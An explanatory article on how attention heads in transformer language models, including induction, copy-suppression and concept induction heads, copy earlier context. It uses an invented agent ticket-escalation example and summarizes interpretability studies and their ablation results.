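# How attention heads copy earlier context into the outputs of language model agents

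## What does an agent read at each step, and what does an attention head do with it?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and using the results. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that continue a text one piece at a time. In a transformer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some heads copy, which means they make the model more likely to repeat something already in the text. Copying is useful when an agent has to pass a file path or a record number from one tool to the next, but harmful when the agent repeats a command that has just failed. A model can also produce the same output by using the meaning of the earlier text, so telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what the model receives as input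 and what a head computes from it.

### The agent transcript

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide an agent into a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of state. The division matters because the model keeps no record between calls. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the interface to the company's Claude models as stateless, so a developer sends the whole conversation history every time. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop. The application sends the user's message with a list of available tools, and the model returns a structured request to use one. The application runs the tool. It then sends a new request that holds the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result, and it goes round again until the model stops asking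 for tools.

The agent transcript is all the text that the model conditions on at a given step, including its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and actions, and the results that tools returned. In an invented example, the instruction is "Today is 14 March. Find Harlow's open ticket and escalate it if it is overdue." The model writes a line of reasoning, "I need to look up the open ticket first", and then a tool call, `find_tickets(customer="Harlow", status="open")`. The harness runs the search and appends the result, `ticket 48213, due 6 March, open`. The model then uses all of this text to produce its next call, `escalate(ticket=48213)`.

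Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early method for mixing reasoning with tool calls, wrote the context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation from the environment and each $a$ an action. They treated a line of reasoning as a special action $\hat{a}_t$ that changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. The model's reasoning at one step is therefore part of its input at the next, on the same footing as a tool result.

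The model also receives user, model and tool messages as a single sequence. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, software builds this sequence from the list of messages, usually adding special markers to show where each speaker's part begins. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply, some models continue the user's message instead. Attention heads work on the whole sequence, and the basic architecture lets a head attend to a failed command as readily as to the instruction that forbids it.

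### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models that appear often in this research, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split in different ways. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which can be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. A ticket number such as 48213 may also take several tokens, so to copy it a model must predict each of them correctly in a row.

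For every possible next token $w$ the model computes a score, the logit $z_w$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The software picks a token from this distribution and appends it to the sequence, and the model predicts the next token from the longer sequence. In the example, the model predicts the last digits of the ticket number from the entire transcript, including the first digits, which it has just written.

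*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream, which connects the input tokens to the logits, as a set of vectors, one for each position in the text. Each vector starts out as a learned representation of the token at its position. Every layer adds to it the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token, to get the logits.

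Every component adds to the same vector, so a logit is the sum of each component's contribution, setting aside a normalization step that rescales the vector. Multiplying one head's output by the column of $W_U$ for a given token gives the amount that head added directly to the token's logit. A head "raises the logit" of a word when this amount is positive. The measure leaves out any effect the head has through later layers, which also read its output.

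None of this changes the model's parameters. Using an example or a fact from the context without further training is called in-context learning, and an agent depends on it throughout a run. For the two question-answering tasks in their study, Yao and colleagues kept PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, frozen and put worked examples of the desired reasoning and tool calls into its prompt, six for one task and three for the other. The model picked up the format from these examples. Elhage and colleagues call simple copying a very primitive form of in-context learning. A word that has occurred once in a document is more likely to occur there again, and a model can use this pattern even in a document it wasn't trained on.

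### What one head computes

Let $x_j$ be the residual-stream vector at position $j$ when it reaches a head, and let $i$ be the current position. The head has four learned matrices, for queries, keys, values and output: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, it computes

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

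The first formula multiplies the current position's query, $x_i W_Q$, by the key, $x_j W_K$, of each position the head can read. The condition $j \le i$ limits these to the current position and earlier ones. A larger product means a better match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the size of the head's query and key vectors (often 64 or 128), keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. For example, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

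In the second formula, the head multiplies the vector at each of those positions by $W_V$ and $W_O$, sums the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the sum to the residual stream at position $i$. In the ticket example, when the model is about to fill in `ticket=`, a head might put most of its weight on the start of "48213" in the tool result. Whether this makes "48213" more likely depends on what the second formula adds to the residual stream.

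### Where a head looks and what it writes

The query and key matrices determine how a head spreads its attention across positions. The value and output matrices determine what it writes for each position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, and they illustrate this with an error in the very small transformers they studied. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends to "keep", and what it writes for that position depends on "keep" alone. It must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found heads with this kind of error.

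So a head can attend to a token without copying it. In the same small models, Elhage and colleagues found a head that attends to "Israel" when the current token is "K" and raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The researchers gave these models short factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the answer is "Apple". In the upper layers, heads at the last position extracted the answer from the vector at "Beats Music", although "Apple" is not in the prompt. The researchers observed this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of the predictions.

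Their study also shows why attention weights are a poor guide to what information a head picks up. By the middle and upper layers, the vector at the last token of a name held much more than that token. When Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary, close to half of the fifty top-scoring tokens were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia. The same may hold in an agent transcript. A head that attends to "March" in the tool result could be picking up the word itself or the outcome of a comparison with today's date that earlier layers stored at that position, and the attention pattern would be the same in both cases.

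A copy head is a head that raises the logit of the token it attends to. The best-known kind is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends to the token that came next. Copying is awkward to measure. One way is to multiply the matrices that lead from an attended token to the logits, $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ (where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors), and look at the diagonal, which gives each token's effect on its own logit. Elhage and colleagues preferred a summary based on eigenvalues, where a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without feed-forward networks were copying to a significant degree. They did not regard the statistic as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some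 tokens that the head attends to. In slightly larger models they also saw heads that carry over the gender, number or tense of nearby words, a looser form of copying that doesn't repeat a specific token.

### Copying and semantic processing

The ticket example contains both things this research tries to separate. One is copying, which here means raising the probability of a token because it appears at the position a head attends to. When the agent writes 48213 into its next call, it repeats a string from the tool result. The ticket number's meaning is irrelevant, so if the tool had returned 59107, a copying model would write that just as easily.

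To decide that the ticket is overdue, the agent has to compare "due 6 March" with "today is 14 March", two phrases from different parts of the transcript, and the conclusion appears in neither. This is semantic processing, which uses the meaning of the earlier text, so the output changes when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. For example, the agent should leave the ticket alone if the due date is 20 March, but still escalate it if the result contains "deadline passed eight days ago" instead.

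A plausible sentence in the agent's reasoning doesn't show whether the model compared the dates or copied from earlier context. If the instruction already contains the word "overdue" and the model writes "the ticket is overdue", a copy head could have supplied the word without any comparison of dates. A better test is to move the due date into the future and check whether the model still writes the sentence.

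Real outputs mix copied text with text the model works out from context. Hugging Face's *Tool use* walks through an example with Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B, an open model of about eight billion parameters. Asked for the temperature in Paris, the model calls a weather function with the unit set to celsius. The function returns only the string "22", and the model answers that the temperature is 22°C. The number matches the tool result exactly, but the unit isn't in that result, so the model had to connect the number with its own earlier call or with the instruction to use local units. A copy head may well have produced the "22", but the output alone is not enough to establish that. Copying is appropriate here because a reworded temperature or ticket number would be useless.

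### Intervening on heads

To find out what a head contributes, researchers change something inside the model and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run, such as one where the tool returned a different ticket number. Attention knockout stops a head from attending to chosen positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero.

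Geva and colleagues proposed attention knockout and applied it, on factual prompts, to every head in a band of neighbouring layers. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60 percent. Researchers still use much the same method. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks attention in windows of four layers and adds controls that block other connections in the same layers.

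All three interventions require access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest systems. Van Duijn and colleagues note that most such work is therefore limited to small models and narrow tasks, apart from studies by the developers of frontier models. They found little evidence of this kind for language models acting as agents.

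## How does a head find an earlier token and copy it?

Suppose a tool result contains `ticket_id 48213`, and much later in the agent transcript the model writes `ticket_id` again and has to predict the next token. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the field name and the number are one token each. A head that attended to 48213 and copied it would supply the right answer, but the position is hard to find. An attention score depends only on the vectors at the current position and the candidate position, and the token 48213 has nothing in common with `ticket_id`. It is relevant only because it came right after `ticket_id` in the tool result.

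Induction heads get around this with the help of another head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks. Soon afterwards, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads in a way that applies to transformers of any size, and argued that they may account for most of what a model gains from its context.

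### Two heads in two layers

The circuit starts with a previous-token head. At every position, this head attends to the token just before and copies its identity into the residual stream. The vector at 48213 then holds both that token's own identity and the identity of its predecessor, `ticket_id`. They occupy different directions in the vector, so a later head can read one without the other.

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at the current position encodes the current token, `ticket_id`. Its keys are computed from the marks, so the key at each earlier position encodes the token just before that position. The product of query and key is large where the two match, so in the example the head attends to 48213, the token after the earlier `ticket_id`. This step is called prefix matching, and it hardly depends on the identity of 48213 itself. In the last step, the value and output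 matrices copy the attended token and raise its logit.

Researchers write the resulting rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It holds for any A and B, so it works on a ticket number that never occurred in the training data. Repeating the rule copies a sequence one token at a time. Once the model has written 48213, that becomes the current token, and the head attends to whatever followed it in the tool result. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat on the mat". It could promote an agent's entire earlier command in the same way, even if that command failed.

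A one-layer transformer can't do this, because it has no earlier head to write the marks. Models with more layers don't all do it the same way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism that uses positions. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested the basic circuit in two-layer attention-only models. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this restored. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches of the current token, and otherwise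 to the first token in the text) recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches of the last two tokens recovered another 10 percent. The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] is therefore a good but incomplete first description of these heads, even in very small models.

### Measuring prefix matching and copying

Reading the circuit off a large model's weights is hard, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Francisco" after "San" because the two words often go together. Random sequences rule out this explanation, because the only reason to expect a token is that it followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

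For the prefix-matching score, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and averaged the attention that the head paid to the positions an induction head should attend to. A score of 0.75 means that three-quarters of the head's attention went there. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used a version that fits in one line. They showed the model a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens twice and computed

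$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. With a sequence of only five tokens, A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, where $t = 1$, and the formula takes its attention to position $t + 1 = 2$, which holds B.

The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. Olsson and colleagues took the head's direct contribution to the logits, subtracted the average and discarded the negative values, leaving only the logits that the head raises. They then compared the rise for the attended token with the rise for all 25 tokens. After rescaling, the score runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended one. A head must score high on both tests to count as an induction head, though there is no sharp cut-off. The tests also have faults. For example, omitting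 the start-of-sequence token gave some heads misleadingly low copying scores.

A high score shows that a head can copy random tokens, but the head may also do other things. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, and that repeated names and whole sentences from the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Another head scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying. When given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier-language word whose translation would come next. It didn't always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, which the researchers attributed to further processing in later layers.

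A third head, with scores of 0.94 and 0.69, handled an invented sorting task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number for that combination, as in "April frog: 0" or "blue pear: 3". When the model had to supply the number, about 65 percent of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type, even where other lines shared a word with the current one. The researchers suggested that these heads follow the same rule but match more loosely, so A and B need only resemble the earlier pair. Later work distinguishes concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of upcoming words rather than their exact tokens.

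### How much of a model's use of context comes from induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a better prediction has a lower loss. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because more text comes before them. The researchers chose these two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

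"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models through training. Early on, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the loss at token 50. In a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that gap, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. The one-layer model didn't form induction heads or show this improvement.

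Predictions of single words in the Harry Potter passage changed as a copying rule would make them change. After the window, models were much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", a sequence that had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley" and they now predicted "Dursley" again.

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. At the same point in training a model may learn to combine heads from different layers in many ways, of which induction is only one. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key mixed in some of the key from the position before:

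$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single head can then match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change even a one-layer model showed the sudden improvement, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. The researchers removed heads one at a time from models of up to six layers, while keeping the attention patterns of later heads as they were in the intact model. In the models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning, probably because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for which copying from the context helps. Small models with feed-forward networks gave similar results, but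 their ablations are harder to interpret because a feed-forward network may combine the outputs of two heads. The effect of removing one head may then not match its importance in normal use.

For the larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations and only 14 or 15 snapshots from training. They judged the evidence that induction heads supply most of the in-context learning in large models to be correlational and of medium strength. Their measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. The score therefore leaves out whatever large models do better with a short context. There is stronger evidence that induction heads exist in larger models. Tom Lieberum applied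 the definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 XL and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

### One match among thousands of tokens

Prefix matching gives the right position a higher score, but the softmax then divides the head's attention among all positions. Suppose the match at 48213 scores 8 and every other position scores 0. Since $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ and $e^0 = 1$, the share of attention that goes to the match in a transcript of 1,000 tokens is

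$$\frac{2981}{2981 + 999} \approx 0.75.$$

In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the same match gets $2981/(2981 + 9999)$, or about 23 percent, because its score is unchanged but there are ten times as many other tokens. To keep 75 percent, its score would need to be about 10.3. Every tenfold increase in length requires roughly another 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of 10.

Real heads don't score all other positions equally, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect. They still show why results on short prompts may not carry over to long agent transcripts. In such transcripts, researchers often study retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage in a long context.

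A second match splits the head's attention. Say the search returned two tickets, `ticket_id 48213` for the customer Harlow and `ticket_id 59107` for the customer Quill. Both numbers come after `ticket_id`, so both score 8. Among 1,000 tokens, each gets $2981/(2 \times 2981 + 998)$, or about 43 percent, of the attention. If the head copies both equally well, it raises both logits by the same amount and doesn't help the model choose between the tickets.

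A longer match can break the tie. If `Harlow ticket_id` appears in the tool result and again at the current position, a head that matches two tokens gives 48213 a higher score. If the scores are 10 for 48213 and 8 for 59107, the attention shares become about 85 and 11 percent. But an agent is more likely to write `escalate(ticket_id=`, with the customer's name far back in the instruction. Then the nearby tokens don't distinguish the two IDs, and the head has to get that information from elsewhere.

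### Choosing among several successors

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences in which this conflict occurs constantly. A simplified example uses three chunks, *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, which repeat in random order. The token after *c* is *a* in the second chunk but *b* in the third, so a head that attends to every token that followed *c* is of little use. The model has to identify the current chunk. In the experiments, each chunk had eight tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A harder version arranged the chunks into larger repeating groups, so that the token after the end of a chunk depended on the group.

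The main tests used three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict the sequences from the context alone. The researchers identified the induction heads with a prefix-matching test and then looked at where these heads attended. Heads in earlier layers were static, meaning they spread their attention over all the successors. Some heads in later layers were adaptive, meaning they came to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on.

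Saanum and colleagues then set the output of every induction head to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing many heads from a small model could damage it in general, so as a control they removed the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads. Accuracy fell only a little or hardly at all, which shows that the damage depended on which heads they removed. However, they removed static and adaptive induction heads together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive ones.

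Saanum and colleagues next asked how an adaptive head gets information about the chunk. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a head's output, to tell whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before. The probes were right more than 90 percent of the time for several heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads. One of them, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head, attending to the token just before. Another attended to several preceding tokens at once. A chain of such heads over successive layers can carry information forward from further and further back, so the mark at a position can record more than one earlier token.

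When the researchers removed the head in layer 13, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the successor from the right chunk. If the removed head had supplied only the basic mark, the induction head should have lost track of successors altogether, though perhaps other heads were still supplying that mark. Removing all the context-matching heads also reduced the models' accuracy sharply, much more than removing the same number of random heads did. The researchers repeated part of the work on four other open models of between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters.

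They also tried ordinary sentences on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 32 prompts. Some of these prompts can't be solved by matching words. In one, the writer loves southern cuisine and has to choose between New York and New Orleans. In another, the writer wants the cousin with a three-letter surname and has to choose between David Chen and David Lee.

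These prompts show that copying and semantic processing can work together in a single prediction. The head may copy "Orleans" from earlier in the text, while the choice of "Orleans" over "York" depends on what the sentence means. Similarly, an agent that picks the right one of two ticket numbers could use its understanding of the request to select the number, then simply copy it. For the ordinary sentences, Saanum and colleagues reported only where the heads attended, so their results don't show how much the heads contributed to the model's answers.

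### Partial matches and n-gram smoothing

In practice a head can also give some weight to positions that match only partly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this by comparing induction heads with n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words in the past. The longer the run of words that must match, the fewer matches there are to count, and a continuation that has never occurred gets a probability of zero. Classical models deal with this by smoothing, which mixes in evidence from shorter matches or adds a small amount to every count.

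D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do both. In their construction, heads in the first layer copy each of the $k$ preceding tokens to the current position. A head in the second layer compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $s$. Let $o_s$ be the number of places in which the two agree. If every place counts the same, the predicted probability of token $m$ is

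$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{s} e^{\beta o_s}\,[x_s = m]}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta o_s}},$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if that token is $m$ and 0 otherwise. Each earlier token in effect votes for its own repetition, with a weight that grows exponentially with the overlap. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply it grows.

Suppose $k = 2$ and a text has one position where both tokens match, ten where one matches and a hundred where neither does. With $\beta = 2$, the full match gets 24 percent of the weight, the partial matches together get 32 percent, and the rest get 44 percent. With $\beta = 5$, the full match gets 93 percent. Without the full match, the partial matches would get about 94 percent, so the head falls back on weaker evidence without a separate rule. With a very large $\beta$, the head counts only full matches whenever there are any, and $\beta = 0$ gives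 the overall frequency of each token in the text.

This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes predictions from contexts of several lengths. The classical method fixes the mixing weights in advance, but in the transformer they depend on how many matches the text contains. Unlike the classical method, the transformer also counts matches with gaps, such as agreement on the second-last token but not on the last.

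The other kind of smoothing uses the special token that many models place at the start of every text. A head can give this token a fixed amount of attention whatever the text contains, which adds a constant $\alpha$ to every count. Suppose there are five possible tokens, and the current context has occurred twice, followed by the same token both times. Strict counting gives that token a probability of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, it gets $(2+1)/(2+5)$, about 43 percent, and each of the others gets about 14 percent.

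To see whether training leads to the same solution, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random sequences made up of five different tokens, where the probabilities for each token depended on the two before it. Without the start token, the trained models spread their attention over full and partial matches and came close to the best possible prediction. With the start token, they gave part of their attention to it instead, at least when different contexts were unrelated. When contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, the models again used partial matches and gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token. A version with only two adjustable numbers, one for each position in the context, predicted as well as the fully trained models.

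These results come from toy transformers that the researchers trained, and language models may weigh matches differently. If a language model's heads also respond to partial matches, a head at `ticket_id` could copy a number from an old result even when the surrounding text is somewhat different. This would happen most when the transcript contains no exact match, which is also when a wrong number does the most harm.

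### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in larger language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a test adapted from research on human memory, they gave each model 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They then recorded the probability the model gave each listed word of coming next, according to its lag, which is its position relative to the first occurrence of the repeated word. Averaging over 5,000 random orders let associations between particular words cancel out. A model that relies on induction should give the highest probability to the word at lag +1, which came just after that first occurrence.

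Most of the models showed a peak at the word right after the repeated one. The peak was clear in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both as base models and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The base version of Mistral favoured lag 0, the repeated word itself, and Llama-3.1-8B showed hardly any preference. People who recall a list also tend to go to neighbouring words, but they do so in both directions, while the models' preference was concentrated on the single next word.

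The researchers then removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores. In the base version of Gemma, the probability of the next word in the list fell from 7.1 percent to 0.2 percent, the same as a random guess among 500 words. As a control, they removed 100 heads chosen at random from outside the top 300. This raised the probability in most of the models but lowered it to 0.5 percent in the base version of Gemma, so the control poorly distinguishes induction heads from other heads in the model with the largest peak. Removing induction heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had a smaller effect than removing the same number from the whole model, which suggests that the copying depends on heads in many layers.

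In a second test, which required actual recall, the prompt contained lists of 14 different letters, each list followed by its copy, and the model had to reproduce the final list. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably. In the intact instruction-tuned Llama, the probability of going from one letter to the next in the list was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 when Bajaj and colleagues removed 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, it fell from 0.97 to zero with 50 induction heads removed and was 1.00 with 50 random heads removed.

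The contrast is less clear in other results. Removing 100 random heads from the instruction-tuned Qwen left a probability of zero, while removing 100 induction heads left 0.25. In base Llama, removing 25 random heads also did slightly more harm than removing 25 induction heads (0.46 against 0.54). Past a certain number, removing any heads seems to break the model. The case for induction heads in these models therefore rests on moderate ablations, where the two conditions differ most clearly.

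Llama's copying also depended heavily on the prompt. When a single word repeated after 500 random ones, Llama barely favoured the word that had followed it the first time, but it copied lists almost perfectly after seeing examples. Several lists with their copies are much stronger evidence that a pattern is starting again than one repeated word is. An agent transcript is closer to the list prompts, since tool calls and results often have the same format at every step.

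### Copy suppression

A model with many copy heads will sometimes copy when it shouldn't. The first "Mrs Potter" is an example, because copying from earlier in the passage would give "Dursley". Some heads work against copying. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers, and left them as an open question. The random ablations in the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models fit with this. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the next word in the list had a probability of 4.4 percent with one random head removed and 6.9 percent with 100 removed. Bajaj and colleagues suggested that some of the removed heads had been counteracting the induction heads, but they didn't identify any such heads.

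McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one such head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers have made a token a likely prediction and that token occurs earlier in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. It then lowers the token's logit, because its output matrices write the attended token with the sign reversed. The head's query reflects the model's current prediction, whereas an induction head's query reflects the current token.

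A model needs suppression heads because several copy heads may respond to the same repetition and together make the model too confident. Suppose copying has given "Dursley" a logit of 3 and "Potter" has a logit of 1. If these are the only candidates, "Dursley" has a probability of 88 percent. A suppression head that lowers its logit by 1 reduces this to 73 percent. "Dursley" is still more likely, but the model's loss is lower if the next word is "Potter".

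Suppression can also make an ablation understate how much a copy head contributes. When researchers remove the copy head, the token it was promoting becomes less likely. The suppression head then pushes that token down less, which restores part of the lost probability. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounts for some of the self-repair seen in language models, where later components compensate for a removed one.

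## How does copying words differ from carrying their meaning?

The induction circuit copies one token at a time, which works for a ticket number but not for a translation. The French "pommes de terre" takes four tokens and the English "potatoes" takes two, with none in common, so a head that copies the next token can't produce one from the other. Models can still translate a list of words in their prompt, so something in them must carry what the words mean.

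In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models have two routes for repeating earlier text, one for tokens and one for meanings. They took the idea from research on reading. People with deep dyslexia can no longer turn letters into sounds but still understand written words, and one such patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". The researchers looked for a similar division in four open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

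### Scoring token and concept induction heads

Feucht and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which carry forward the meaning of an upcoming word or phrase. To find concept induction heads, they used words that take several tokens, such as the bird name "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing".

The clean prompt is a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so only the final "w" hints at the word. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before "w" in the clean prompt and patched it into the same position in the corrupted one. They then measured how much more likely the model was to write "ax" after "w". Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names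 and phrases, this gives the head's concept copying score,

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\bigl[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt with } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\bigr],$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word. The patch comes one position before "w". A head that copies only the next token would therefore promote "w", and a rise in "ax" suggests that the head was carrying the whole word. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the effect on the very next one.

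A head could also raise "ax" by copying any two tokens in a row, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues tested for this by measuring the effect on the second token in a sequence of random tokens. In all four models, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

The heads that score highest on the two measures are mostly different, and the two scores were not positively correlated in any of the models. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token induction heads attend to "window", the token they are about to copy. Its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. However, the head with the third-highest token score in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words.

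Single heads have very small effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next-best head had roughly a tenth of that effect. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that the model depends on those heads.

### Removing one route at a time

To test that, Feucht and colleagues removed the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary documents. The model had to continue a numbered list based on an earlier list of ten words. Depending on the version, the second list repeated the first (in English words or in nonsense made of random tokens) or gave translations, synonyms or antonyms.

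In Llama-2-7B, removing token induction heads made the model fail at copying nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept induction heads had the opposite effect. Neither ablation harmed the copying of ordinary English words, presumably because either set of heads is enough for that task. Because the two ablations impaired different tasks, general damage from removing many heads can't explain the results.

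The division between concept heads and token heads was less clear in the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also hurt nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggested that the two routes may not have fully separated, since Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. In Llama-2-7B, the division was also weaker for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same.

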